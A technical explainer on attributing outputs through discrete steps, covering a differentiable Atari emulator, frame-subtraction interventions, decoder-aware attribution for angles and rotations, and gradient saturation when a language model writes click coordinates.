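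The Atari suits this purpose because its processor, the 6507, is a cheaper version of the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. They could not try gradient methods on the original, which has no derivatives. Maier and colleagues wrote two versions of the console, one in the programming language Julia and one in JAX, a Python library that computes derivatives automatically. Coding agents wrote large parts of both, so the checks matter. The team compared each version with XITARI, an emulator DeepMind released, on 64 games. In every game, all 128 bytes of memory matched over 30 frames and all 33,600 pixels over 60 frames. These comparisons cover only about a second of play per game after start-up, but the *Space Invaders* scene in the gradient study, 35 seconds in, also matches XITARI pixel for pixel.

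### From the joystick to the pixels

The input is discrete too. Farama Foundation's *Atari* page, which documents a widely used software interface to these games, numbers the legal actions: 0 is to do nothing, 1 is to fire, and 2 to 5 are up, right, left and down. The joystick has no setting between "nothing" and "right", so taking a derivative with respect to "right" requires treating an on/off input as continuous and asking what a slight change in it would do.

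Pressing the joystick first changes a bit in a chip called the RIOT, which also holds the console's memory and a timer. The game program on the cartridge reads that bit and updates the number that records the cannon's position. Hackaday's *Inside Raiders Of The Lost Ark (Atari Style)* (2026) explains that another game on the console does this kind of work between one picture and the next, because doing it while the television draws would leave visible flaws on the screen.

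The console has no memory to store a picture. A second chip, the TIA, generates each line as the television's electron beam sweeps across it, and the program has to supply the right settings in time. *Programming like it's 1977* (Tornhill, 2024) describes having to trace and time the beam to output any graphics. To place a movable figure, or *sprite*, the program triggers a position register at the right moment in the beam's sweep, so the timing of that instruction determines the sprite's column. The TIA then computes each pixel from the sprite's shape and colour, and from priority rules for which object shows when two overlap.

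Several steps on this path are discrete. The joystick sets a bit, the program usually tests that bit and branches, the position is a whole number, and the column is one of 160. A zero derivative at any one of these steps makes the whole gradient zero.

### What a stored choice can pass back

Some derivatives can pass through a discrete choice. Image classifiers often contain a max-pooling layer, which divides its input into small blocks and keeps only the largest number from each. On the forward pass, the software records which number was largest. On the backward pass, it sends the derivative to that number and zero to the others in the block. As in the earlier example of picking the largest of three numbers, the largest value gets a derivative but its position does not.

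Maier and colleagues treat the choices inside the Atari in the same way. The emulator records which object owns each pixel and which bit of the sprite's shape lights it, and then passes the derivative back to whatever the machine selected. Memory reads follow the same principle. If $r$ is the list of bytes in memory and $a$ is an address, the soft version of the emulator writes the read as

$$\mathrm{peek}(r,a) = \mathbf{1}_a^{\top} r = r_a$$

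where $\mathbf{1}_a$ is a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 at position $a$ and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the memory holds 12, 40, 7 and 99, and the program reads address 2, counting from zero. Multiplying by (0, 0, 1, 0) and adding gives 7, exactly as an ordinary read would. The derivative with respect to the memory is (0, 0, 1, 0), so a change in the third byte passes straight through and the other bytes have no effect. Chaining such reads together makes it possible to ask which byte on the cartridge a pixel's colour came from. The formula still gives no derivative with respect to the address.

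A simplified row of the screen shows the same division. The background is 0, and a cannon three pixels wide starts at column 5 with a brightness of 10, so columns 5, 6 and 7 have the value 10. Raising the brightness to 10.1 raises each of these pixels by 0.1, so each has a derivative of 1 with respect to brightness. Raising the starting column to 5.1 changes nothing, because the machine can only draw at whole columns. The picture therefore has an exact derivative with respect to the cannon's colour and shape, but a zero derivative with respect to its position.

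Some gradients in the rest of the machine are also zero. The program's instructions are also bytes in memory, and the emulator uses each instruction byte to select one of 256 operations. In the mode that Maier and colleagues run, this selection is a hard switch, which passes no derivative back to the instruction byte. Replacing one instruction byte could crash the game, but a gradient through that switch would give the byte a score of zero.

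### A sampler for the cannon's position

For *Space Invaders*, the plain derivative taken through the whole-number position is zero everywhere. Maier and colleagues call it the naive gradient and point out that a saliency map built on it would lead people to conclude that the joystick does not affect the screen. IG would also return zero, as it did for the column function.

Their remedy is a *differentiable sampler*, which image-processing networks use to shift and rotate pictures. It lets the cannon stand between two columns and shares each of its pixels between them in proportion to how close they are. If the cannon starts at position $x$ and its $j$-th pixel has brightness $s_j$, screen column $i$ receives

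$$p_i(x) = \sum_j s_j \max\big(0,\; 1 - |i - (x + j)|\big)$$

The table applies this to the row described above.

| | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 | Column 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannon at 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cannon at 5.25 | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Cannon at 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slope at 5.25 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

As the cannon moves right, the column at its left edge darkens and the column just beyond its right edge brightens. The middle doesn't change because each column there loses as much as it gains. The sampler gave the same kind of picture on the real game screen. The derivative with respect to RIGHT highlighted the cannon's moving edges, and 100% of its magnitude fell on the cannon.

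Maier and colleagues also asked the reverse question, taking rightward movement of the cannon as the output and differentiating it with respect to each joystick direction. The result was +35.7 for RIGHT, −35.7 for LEFT, and 0 for UP and DOWN, while the naive gradient was 0 for all four. The size of 35.7 depends on the units of movement, so the informative parts are the signs and the symmetry, which both match how the game works.

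The 100% result confirms only that the repaired path works, and Maier and colleagues claim no more than that, calling the study a proof of concept. They placed the sampler on the cannon's position because they already knew that the joystick moves the cannon, and a derivative that can reach the screen only through that position cannot highlight an invader. A harder test would be to put a sampler on every sprite and check whether the derivative still picked out the cannon. Someone studying an unfamiliar program would have to do something like this, because they would not know in advance which position needed repair.

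The sampler's triangular weights also have a kink at every whole number, and these are exactly the positions the Atari uses. At $x = 5$, the slope therefore depends on the direction. Moving right darkens column 5 and brightens column 8, while moving left darkens column 7 and brightens column 4. The software needs a convention for choosing a slope at such points. Using the slope on the side towards which the joystick pushes would be reasonable here, but that is another decision about the stand-in that the console's behaviour doesn't settle.

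### Soft branches and soft selection

Position is the most visible discretising step in the console, but a processor constantly performs others. One of the most common is the conditional branch, in which the processor tests a single bit, the flag, and either continues with the next instruction or jumps to another. If the processor takes the branch, it adds an extra $\delta$ to the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction.

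The soft version lets the flag $f$ take any value from 0 to 1 and rescales it to $z = 2f - 1$, so that −1 means no and +1 means yes. (For branches that jump when the flag is clear, the sign is reversed.) A sigmoid, which is a smooth S-shaped curve, then replaces the jump:

$$g = \sigma(\alpha z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha z}}, \qquad \mathrm{pc}_{\text{soft}} = \mathrm{pc}_{\text{next}} + g\,\delta$$

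Here $\alpha$ is the *sharpness*. A large $\alpha$ makes the curve resemble a step. The slope of the gate is $\alpha g(1-g)$, which is small if the curve is shallow everywhere, or if it is steep but $z$ has moved past the steep part. To show this, Maier and colleagues let the gate blend a left and a right position for one invader, and measured the gradient on the screen at $z = 0.25$ for three values of sharpness. The first two result columns below correspond to their test. The last column gives the value of the same formula at $z = 1$.

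| Sharpness $\alpha$ | Slope at $z = 0.25$ | Relative to the largest | Slope at $z = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.470 | 0.53 | 0.210 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.133 | 0.15 | 0.00000004 |

At $z = 0.25$, a sharpness of 6 gives the largest gradient. But when the emulator runs, the flags are exact bits, so $z$ is always +1 or −1, and there a sharpness of 2 gives a gradient about fourteen times that of 6. The machine behaves the same way in every row, so the size of the score reflects the choice of sharpness at least as much as anything about the branch. Comparing the scores of two inputs only makes sense if both went through the same kind of stand-in.

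The slope is also multiplied by $\delta$, the length of the jump in bytes. A branch that skips 100 bytes gets ten times the derivative of one that skips 10, even if the longer jump lands on code that does nothing visible.

*Soft selection* extends the idea from two options to many. Each option $k$ has a score $\ell_k$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights,

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

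where $T$ is the *temperature*. The output is then the weighted average of all the options. Suppose columns 80, 81 and 82 have scores of 3, 2 and 1. At $T = 1$ the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the average column is 80.42. Raising the score of column 81 by 0.1 moves the average by about 0.014. At $T = 0.1$ column 80 has practically all the weight, and the same change moves the average by less than 0.0001. As the temperature approaches zero, soft selection turns into picking the winner, and the derivative disappears along with the softness.

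Maier and colleagues illustrated the effect of temperature by sampling a sprite's column 100 times at each setting and averaging the pictures. At the lowest temperature the sprite stayed sharp, with a spread of about 1.3 pixels. At higher temperatures the spread grew to about 3 and then 6 pixels. With a wider spread, the gradient can reflect columns farther away, as it did with wider noise for the column function, but it then applies to a blurrier picture.

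### Exact values with substitute slopes

Blurring the values themselves can change how the game runs. Maier and colleagues tested this by running *Space Invaders* in a fully relaxed mode, which rounds the results of soft branches and blurred memory reads and passes them to the next instruction. A soft branch falls short of its target by $|\delta|/(1+e^{\alpha})$, and rounding corrects the error if it is less than half a byte. At a sharpness of $\alpha = 5$, this works for branches of up to 74 bytes, but the game contains one of 122, and the run went wrong at instruction 1,216. At $\alpha = 6$, it works for branches of up to 202 bytes, which is more than any branch on this processor can span.

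Memory reads set a similar limit on temperature, because a blurred read averages the byte at an address with its neighbours. With the sharpness at 6, a temperature of 0.14 gave an exact run over 3,000 instructions. At 0.15 the run diverged at instruction 803, and at 0.18 it diverged at instruction 2. Just beyond the limit, errors can be hard to notice. In one case the relaxed game matched the real one for about 40 seconds before a single read rounded the wrong way, and in another the game stayed recognisable but was missing a column of invaders. An attribution computed after the run diverges would apply to a slightly different game.

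The *straight-through estimator* avoids the problem by taking the value from the real machine and the slope from the soft version:

$$\mathrm{STE}(\text{soft}, \text{hard}) = \text{soft} + \mathrm{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft})$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operator, which blocks the derivative. The earlier program computes a position as $40 + 10u$ and rounds it. With $u = 4.03$, the soft value is 80.3 and the hard value is 80. The formula gives 80.3 + (80 − 80.3) = 80, so the figure appears in the correct column. Because $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the bracketed term as a constant, the derivative is that of the soft value, 10.

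Maier and colleagues prove that their soft machine, built this way, behaves exactly like the hard one. If $\Phi_S$ and $\Phi_H$ stand for one step of the soft and hard versions, then

$$\Phi_S(x) = \Phi_H(x)$$

for every state $x$ that the machine can reach, whatever the sharpness and temperature. The proof goes through the operations one by one. A one-hot read returns the same byte as an ordinary read, both versions use the same switch to choose an instruction and the same whole-number arithmetic, and the straight-through formula returns the hard value of a branch. One step from the same state therefore leads to the same next state, and repeating the argument covers a run of any length. The equality is exact even though the soft version stores its numbers in floating-point form, because the 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 without error and the Atari never needs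 one that large.

The theorem guarantees the values but puts almost no constraint on the gradient. The proof doesn't require the soft value to be a sensible approximation. If a programmer replaced every soft value with its negative, the bracket would still cancel it and the game would run perfectly, but the derivatives would have the wrong sign. A straight-through gradient is therefore only as good as the soft value used to compute it. Maier and colleagues call their results *surrogate gradients* throughout, and state that these are estimators for the hard machine and not its derivative, which is still zero or undefined.

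The column function from the previous section, $\lfloor 4u + 0.5v + 0.6 \rfloor$, shows the drawback of this. With the unrounded sum as the soft value, the straight-through gradient is 4 for $u$ and 0.5 for $v$ at every point, which is a fair description of the program and matches the result from wide noise. But averaging this gradient along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), as IG does, gives scores of 4 and 0.5, which add up to 4.5, while the figure moved 5 columns. Completeness fails because the gradient comes from the unrounded sum, while the change in columns comes from the rounded one. Checking the total normally reveals a bad approximation of the IG integral, but here the gap would remain however many points were added.

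One link in the *Space Invaders* path is also hard to follow from the equations alone. The exact memory read passes a derivative to the byte it returns but not to the address it reads from. The program counter is an address, so a derivative that reaches it through a soft branch cannot continue through the next instruction fetch. If the game tests the joystick with a branch, some other route must carry the derivative from the joystick to the cannon's stored position. A direct link that adds to the position for RIGHT and subtracts from it for LEFT would produce the values of +35.7 and −35.7. Such a link would describe the game correctly, but the emulator's designers would have had to supply it.

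### Pressing RIGHT and subtracting the frames

We can instead save the complete state of the console, run it for a few frames with the joystick released, and keep the last picture. We then restore the saved state, run it for the same number of frames with RIGHT held down, and subtract the first picture from the second. Any pixel that differs depended on the joystick. This is an intervention in the strict sense, because we set one variable from outside and let the emulator compute everything that depends on it.

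For the simplified row, moving the cannon from column 5 to column 6 gives a difference of −10 at column 5 and +10 at column 8, exactly matching the sampler's slope. The two differ for larger movements. If holding RIGHT moves the cannon two columns, the difference shows two darkened and two brightened pixels, while the sampler's slope still covers only one at each edge. If the cannon is already at the right end of its track, pressing RIGHT doesn't move it, so subtraction gives RIGHT a score of zero. A surrogate gradient with a fixed link between joystick and position would still give a nonzero score, unless its designer had also modelled the limit.

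The intervention needs no sampler, sharpness or temperature. It also doesn't require knowing that the cannon has a position, because the changed pixels show what moved. For the same reason, it works on an ordinary emulator that doesn't provide derivatives.

Perturbation does need a way to restore the machine exactly. Saving the 128 bytes of memory is not enough, because the next picture also depends on the processor's registers, the timer, the settings inside the TIA and, for larger cartridges, the section of the program the processor can currently access. Maier and colleagues found that their most persistent mismatches with XITARI came from timing, including the state of the timer after a reset and counters that games never set again after start-up. A saved state that left out such a counter could produce differences not caused by the joystick.

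The console must also be deterministic, so that two runs with the same input give the same picture. Emulators mostly are, but Maier and colleagues found an exception in XITARI. One game's demonstration mode draws random numbers from cartridge memory that hasn't been written to yet, and XITARI filled that memory from the time of day instead of from the seed that was supposed to fix it. The game differed on every run, but only on the screen, so checks of the console's own memory missed it. In such a game, subtracting two frames would attribute random changes to the joystick. Running the same input twice before the experiment would expose the problem, because the two pictures should be identical. If the randomness can't be removed, the experimenter has to average over many pairs of runs.

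The experimenter must still choose what to do with the joystick in the comparison run and how many frames to run before comparing. Pushing the joystick left instead of leaving it alone would roughly double the displacement of a cannon with room on both sides. After one or two frames, the difference may contain little besides the cannon. After several seconds, it may also include shots that hit or missed because the cannon had moved. Those pixels do depend on the joystick, but only through a long chain of events. The experimenter has to make these choices explicitly, whereas similar choices in a surrogate gradient are implicit in the design of the stand-in.

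An experimenter can also intervene in the middle of the path, for instance by changing the stored position. Atrey and colleagues tested agents in a similar way, changing a game's state and letting its normal drawing process produce the picture. With an original cartridge, the experimenter must first find which byte holds the position. *JAXtari* (2026), a separate project from the JAX version of Maier and colleagues' console that has the same name, avoids this search by rewriting Atari-style games so that researchers can change objects and rules in the source code. The results then apply to the rewritten game and may not hold for the program on the original cartridge.

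Repeating the joystick experiment for each direction would provide known answers for scoring saliency, IG, surrogate gradients and other perturbation methods. Maier and colleagues have left that work for later. They did not rank attribution methods or study a trained player, and by early October 2026 they did not appear to have published a follow-up that does. For now, the Atari evidence comes from one scene in one game, where the naive gradient failed as the mathematics predicts and a purpose-built repair recovered the known answer.

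Gradients have a clearer advantage when there are many candidate causes. Testing the joystick's four directions takes only five runs, including one with the joystick released. Testing each byte of a 4,096-byte cartridge once would take 4,097 runs, whereas one backward pass gives every byte a score. That pass added about 5% to the running time when Maier and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of the console together on an older graphics card. The same card handled about 2.95 million processor instructions per second, so 4,097 runs of 3,000 instructions each would take a little over four seconds. Longer runs would take proportionally more time, and someone would still have to choose a replacement for each byte, since changing one number in an instruction can turn it into a different instruction.

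## Angles, gaze and rotations read off raw coordinates

The cannon's column has a zero derivative because the console can only draw at whole columns. Neural networks often predict positions that vary continuously, such as a time on a clock face, the direction someone is looking or the orientation of a car. These outputs have ordinary derivatives, but attribution can still go wrong, for a reason unrelated to jumps.

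When a network outputs an angle as a single number, 359° and 1° are far apart, although the directions differ by only 2°. Outputting the angle's sine and cosine instead avoids this, because both change smoothly through a full turn. For rotations in three dimensions, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that no set of four or fewer numbers can represent them all continuously, so quaternions, a popular four-number representation, are discontinuous. In their tests, networks using discontinuous representations still made errors of over 170° at some rotations after training had converged.

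They proposed six numbers instead, read as two arrows in space. The Gram–Schmidt procedure scales the first arrow to length one, removes any part of the second that points along the first, scales what is left to length one, and adds a third arrow at right angles to both. The three arrows define a rotation. A fixed step like this, which turns a network's raw coordinates into a prediction, is called a *decoder*. *PosePlaner* (2026) points out that the discontinuity lies in turning a rotation into numbers, and that the usual decoders, which turn numbers into a rotation, are continuous.

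### Changes the decoder discards

In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Zaer Bin Zaqy and Brinnae Bent argue that an explanation should apply to the decoded prediction, because raw coordinates can change when the prediction does not. The simplest decoder is normalisation, which divides a vector by its length. The outputs $z = (3, 4)$ and $2z = (6, 8)$ both decode to $(0.6, 0.8)$, so an input that only doubles the length has no effect on the predicted direction. Attributing the sum of the coordinates would still credit that input, because the sum rises from 7 to 14.

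The *decoder differential* gives the first-order change in the prediction for a small change in the raw coordinates. If the network is $z = f(x)$ and the decoder is $y = \pi(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$D(\pi \circ f) = D\pi \cdot Df$$

For normalisation, with $p = z/\lVert z\rVert$,

$$D\pi(z) = \frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\left(I - pp^{\top}\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of a change parallel to the arrow and keeps the perpendicular part. At (3, 4), adding (0.06, 0.08) lengthens the arrow without turning it, while adding (−0.08, 0.06), a perpendicular step of the same size, turns it by about 0.02 radians, or 1.1°. A direction is *decoder-null* if the decoder differential is zero along it, as it is along (0.06, 0.08) here. Normalisation has one such direction, and Gram–Schmidt has three because it maps six numbers to a rotation, which has only three degrees of freedom.

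An input that changes the raw output only in ways the decoder ignores should get no credit, because otherwise two networks that always make the same predictions can have different attributions. Suppose we multiply a network's raw output by a positive factor that grows with the brightness of the background and equals 1 for a particular photograph. Every predicted direction stays the same. But if the raw output for that photograph is (3, 4), the derivative of the coordinate sum with respect to brightness rises by 7 times the slope of the factor, so the background now looks important.

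Real networks drift along these directions. *Projective Manifold Gradient Layer for Deep Rotation Regression* (2021) describes a training method for rotations that steadily shrank the raw output until its designers added a small term to keep the output's length stable.

### Removing the length too late

IG needs the correction at every point of its path. Bin Zaqy and Bent show this with a network of two inputs,

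$$f(a,b) = e^{b}(\sin a, \cos a)$$

where $a$ is the predicted angle and $b$ affects only the length. The path runs from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1), so the prediction turns by a right angle. *Direct angular IG* differentiates the decoded angle all along the path. It gives $a$ a score of π/2, or 1.57, and $b$ a score of zero.

*Endpoint-projected IG* computes ordinary IG for the sine and cosine coordinates separately, and removes the length direction only at the end. On this path it gives $b$ a score of

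$$-e\int_0^1 e^{\tau}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)d\tau \approx -2.56$$

At the start, the arrow lies along the cosine axis, so lengthening it raises the cosine coordinate. At the end, the arrow lies along the sine axis, so changing the cosine coordinate would turn it. Endpoint projection therefore counts the early lengthening as turning. Input $a$ gets a score of 5.28, and the two scores add up to 2.72, which isn't the change in angle. The total also depends on the output's length at both ends of the path, so doubling the raw output everywhere would quadruple the scores.

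Integrated gradients applied directly to an angle satisfies completeness for the angle tracked continuously along the path. If the prediction went all the way round the circle, the scores would add up to a full turn even though the first and last predictions are the same.

Perturbation methods need similar care when they subtract angles. A prediction that moves from 23:50 to 00:10 has changed by 20 minutes, but subtracting the two clock times gives 23 hours and 40 minutes. LIME's linear fit would treat this as a huge effect. Measuring the shorter way round the circle gives the correct difference and requires no derivatives.

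### Half an image that cannot matter

To measure how much credit goes to the wrong pixels, Bin Zaqy and Bent built 64-by-64-pixel images in which the left half encodes a direction and the contrast of stripes in the right half sets only the length of the output. One branch of the network computes the direction from the left half, another computes the length from the right half, and the network multiplies the two. The right half therefore cannot change the decoded prediction, and any credit it receives is an error.

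They tested Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's internal feature maps, weighting each by a derivative of the output. When the weights came from the combined size of the raw coordinates' derivatives, 50% of the attribution fell on the irrelevant half for directions in a plane, and 72% for directions in space. Keeping only the part of each derivative that reflects a change in the output vector's direction reduced this to at most 0.04%. Keeping only the part that reflects a change in its length put nearly all the attribution on the irrelevant half, which confirms that the misplaced attribution came from changes in length.

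The 72% comes from only 30 test images and from a network designed to keep direction and length apart. When a single network processed the whole image, the three versions of Grad-CAM scored almost the same. That network also had more layers, so Bin Zaqy and Bent ran a cleaner test, feeding increasing amounts of the left half's features into the length branch. Across 35 training runs, the advantage of removing the length part from simple saliency maps fell from 0.63 to 0.40 of total attribution. The error is likely to be smaller in networks that use the same features for direction and length, but it was still large at the highest level of sharing they tried.

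### Blind points

Some networks already normalise their output, so there is no length to remove. Their attributions can still miss important inputs if computed for a single number, such as the sum of the coordinates.

A network might predict the time of day as a point on a 24-hour circle, with midnight at angle zero. The sum of the angle's sine and cosine is highest at 3:00 and lowest at 15:00, so it is nearly flat around those times. Moving the prediction by 20 minutes changes the sum by 0.123 at 9:00 but only by 0.005 at 3:00. An input that shifts the predicted time would therefore get almost no credit near 3:00.

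Bin Zaqy and Bent call these *blind points* and prove that every smooth scalar summary on a circle or sphere has them, because it must have a maximum and a minimum. Choosing a different sum moves the blind points but doesn't remove them. In two or more dimensions, information is also lost away from the blind points, because a gaze can turn up and down or left and right, but the slope of a single number responds to turns along only one line.

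The alternative is to keep the full differential. For each pixel, the software finds how all the raw coordinates respond, passes this response through the decoder differential, and scores the pixel by the size of the resulting movement. This takes one backward pass per output coordinate instead of one in total. In a version of the synthetic rotation test, attribution of the coordinate sum put about half its credit on the relevant side for images near a blind point, while the full differential put more than 99.9% there.

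### Deleting pixels from real photographs

The correct attribution for a real photograph is unknown, so Bin Zaqy and Bent blacked out the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the prediction moved. They trained five copies of a network from different random starting points on MPIIGaze, a gaze-estimation dataset, and used 2,996 images of one person. Deleting the top 10% of pixels moved the predicted gaze by an average of 4.5° when Grad-CAM on the coordinate sum chose the pixels, and by 6.5°, or 44% more, when Grad-CAM with the full differential chose them. The advantage was reliable up to 50% deletion and disappeared by 70%. These networks already normalise their output, so the gain comes from keeping every direction of movement, not from removing the output's length.

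The results on PASCAL3D+, a dataset of photographs labelled with object orientations, separate the two problems more directly. All three versions below use the six-number code, and the movement is an average over deletions from 10% to 90%.

| What Grad-CAM explains | Ignores decoder-null changes | Movement of the predicted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six raw coordinates | No | 48.9° |
| Sum of the entries of the decoded rotation | Yes | 49.2° |
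| Full differential | Yes | 63.0° |

The full differential gained 14.1° over the raw sum. Almost none of this gain came from ignoring decoder-null changes, since the sum of the decoded entries ignores them too. Some of it may have come from a difference in processing, because both sums went through a step that sets negative heatmap values to zero and the full differential did not.

Results were mixed for time of day, an output that lies on a circle. Bin Zaqy and Bent trained four kinds of network to tell the time of day from photographs of plants, and tested one trained copy of each. The table shows how far the predicted time moved on average, in hours. Occlusion, a perturbation method, covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the prediction moves.

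| Network | Grad-CAM, coordinate sum | Grad-CAM, turning part | IG, raw coordinates | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.10 | 1.58 | 6.16 | 6.86 |
| ResNet50 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 7.06 | 7.62 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.65 | 1.94 | 6.34 | 6.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10 | 0.73 | 8.43 | 8.11 |

Passing Grad-CAM through the decoder helped on two networks and hurt on the other two. Direct angular IG, which is correct in principle, scored within 0.04 hours of ordinary IG on all four. Even IG applied to the length of the output, which has no effect on the predicted time, came within 0.02 hours of IG applied to the coordinate sum. The test may separate the versions of IG so poorly because about 90% of each image is black background, so a map that merely finds the visible parts could delete nearly all of them at the first step.

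Occlusion also did well on gaze. On the one trained copy where Bin Zaqy and Bent compared the two methods, it moved the prediction by 11.0° on average, against 9.5° for Grad-CAM with the full differential. An earlier version of occlusion, with smaller patches and a different way of spreading their scores over pixels, moved it by 9.4°, so the details of the perturbation matter here as they did for the column function. Occlusion needed 169 runs of the network per image, while the full differential needed three backward passes. The deletion test somewhat favours occlusion, because both black out parts of the image.

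### When the decoder picks a winner

Explaining a logit instead of the chosen category avoids the zero-gradient problem, but a logit can change without affecting the output, just as an arrow's length can change without affecting its direction. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities and the chosen category unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that a logit's gradient can be made into almost anything. Adding the same arbitrary function of the image to all the logits changes every logit's saliency map without changing any predictions. Perturbation methods have the same weakness if they measure the change in a logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure probabilities or accuracy.

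The earlier classifier with a cat logit of $2x$ and a dog logit of $1 + x$ shows the effect on a small scale. The cat logit has a slope of 2, but half of that is shared with the dog logit and does nothing to separate the two. Differentiating through softmax removes the shared part. The derivative of the probability of class $c$ with respect to an input $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

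so only differences between logits count. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for whole Grad-CAM heatmaps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities for this reason, but they make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM whose gradients tend to vanish when the network is very confident. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, the factor in front of the difference is only about 0.001.

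Softmax works here because it is smooth. Bin Zaqy and Bent assume a smooth decoder and don't discuss one that picks the largest score, but we can infer from their definitions what would happen. If the decoder picks the position of the largest of 3, 7 and 5, as in the earlier example, its differential is zero and every direction is decoder-null. This includes lowering the 7 and raising the 5, which would eventually change the winner. A method that gives no credit to decoder-null directions would therefore discard the relevant changes along with the irrelevant ones, and give no credit to anything.

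Finite changes can still distinguish them. Adding 10 to all three numbers leaves the second option chosen, but adding 3 to the last number changes the choice to the third.

Networks that locate a person's joints in a photograph often end with such a decoder. They produce a heatmap of likely positions and report its highest point, a step that *Integral Human Pose Regression* (2017) describes as non-differentiable. The paper replaces the highest point with the average position, weighted by the heatmap. A network trained and used this way has a continuous output, and its derivative is exact. But if the network reports the highest point and only the explanation uses the average, the two positions can be far apart. For example, if a heatmap puts 60% of its weight on a wrist at column 20 and 40% on the other wrist at column 60, the network reports column 20, but the derivative is for the average,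 column 36, where there may be no wrist.

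## A language model's chosen word or click position

A language model can also report a position on a screen by writing text. Suppose a model receives a screenshot with the instruction "click Submit" and writes "x=523, y=217", and a program reads the numbers and clicks there. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In this example, each digit is one token. At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the token with the highest logit, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The digit 5 is therefore one category among many, with no built-in order that puts it between 4 and 6.

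Picking a token is a discretising step, so the number 523 has a derivative of zero with respect to almost any change in the screenshot. Attribution methods for language models normally explain the log-probability of the chosen token instead, which is continuous. For an answer of several tokens, they add up the log-probabilities:

$$\log p(523) = \log p(5) + \log p(2 \mid 5) + \log p(3 \mid 52)$$

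Each term is the log-probability of one digit given the digits before it.

### Digits and distances

The three terms count equally, although the digits affect the click position by very different amounts. Changing only the 5 to a 4 moves the click by 100 pixels, while changing only the 3 to a 4 moves it by one. Suppose that covering part of the screenshot lowers the probability of the chosen digit from 0.9 to 0.6, and that the lost 0.3 goes to the neighbouring digit. The log-probability falls by 0.41 whichever digit it is, but the click shifts by an average of 30 pixels for the hundreds digit and 0.3 pixels for the units digit.

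Round numbers cause the opposite error. If a model gives 499 and 500 a probability of one half each, its answer is certain to within a pixel, but its first digit is equally likely to be 4 or 5. An input that settles the choice doubles the probability of the chosen first digit, so it gets a large score even though it moves the click by at most one pixel. A digit's value also depends on how many digits follow it, since the 5 stands for 500 in "523" and for 50 in "52".

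One smooth alternative is the probability-weighted coordinate, $\bar{x} = \sum_x p(x)\,x$, a form of soft selection measured in pixels. If the first of three digits is 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, and the other digits are fixed, raising the logit of the 5 moves the average by 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 pixels per unit of logit. The same split in the units digit gives 0.09 pixels, while the log-probability of the 5 has a slope of 0.1 in both cases. In a real model the later digits depend on the earlier ones, so computing an exact average over three-digit numbers requires the digit probabilities after each of 111 possible beginnings, counting the empty one.

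The average is misleading when the probabilities have two peaks, as with the two wrists in the previous section. Suppose the screen has two Submit buttons, at columns 120 and 820, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the model clicks at column 120. An input that raises the first probability to 0.95 moves the average by 280 pixels but doesn't move the click. An input that swaps the two probabilities moves the average by only 70 pixels but moves the click by 700.

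The average also becomes nearly flat when the model is confident. If the probability of the 5 rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the slope falls from 9 pixels per unit of logit to 0.1. The log-probability also flattens as confidence rises.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, prove a limit on how large the gradient of a log-probability can be. The log-probability of a token $y$ is its own logit minus a term that involves all the logits:

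$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative is $1 - p_y$ with respect to the token's own logit, and $-p_c$ with respect to the logit of any other token $c$. The squared length of this list of derivatives is

$$(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{c \neq y} p_c^2 \;\le\; 2(1-p_y)^2$$

The inequality holds because the other probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, and the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. To get from the logits back to the input $u$, the chain rule multiplies by the Jacobian $J$, which is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every part of the input. The result is

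$$\lVert \nabla_u \log p_y \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)\,\lVert J \rVert$$

where $\lVert J \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a small change. The factor in front of it is 0.14 at a probability of 0.9, 0.014 at 0.99 and 0.0014 at 0.999.

Saturation is different from the zero-gradient problem, but it can also hide an input that decides the answer. Xu and colleagues describe a two-token model with logits $20u$ and 0. At $u = 1$, the first token is almost certain, and the gradient of its log-probability is about 0.00000004. Changing $u$ to −1 makes the model write the second token. IG detects the effect of $u$ in this case if its path starts at $u = -1$.

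Such confidence is common. Xu and colleagues found that for one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the alternatives to the chosen tokens had less than 1% of the probability on average.

For a single token, the factor $1 - p$ scales every input's score equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it distorts explanations that add or compare scores from several tokens, especially the digits of a written coordinate. Suppose the model gives the hundreds digit a probability of 0.999 and the units digit a probability of 0.6. The picture of the button supports the hundreds digit with a slope of 2, and a stray line of text supports the units digit with a slope of 0.5. After multiplication by $1 - p$, the button scores 0.002 and the stray text scores 0.2. The text, which can move the click by a few pixels, now scores 100 times higher than the button.

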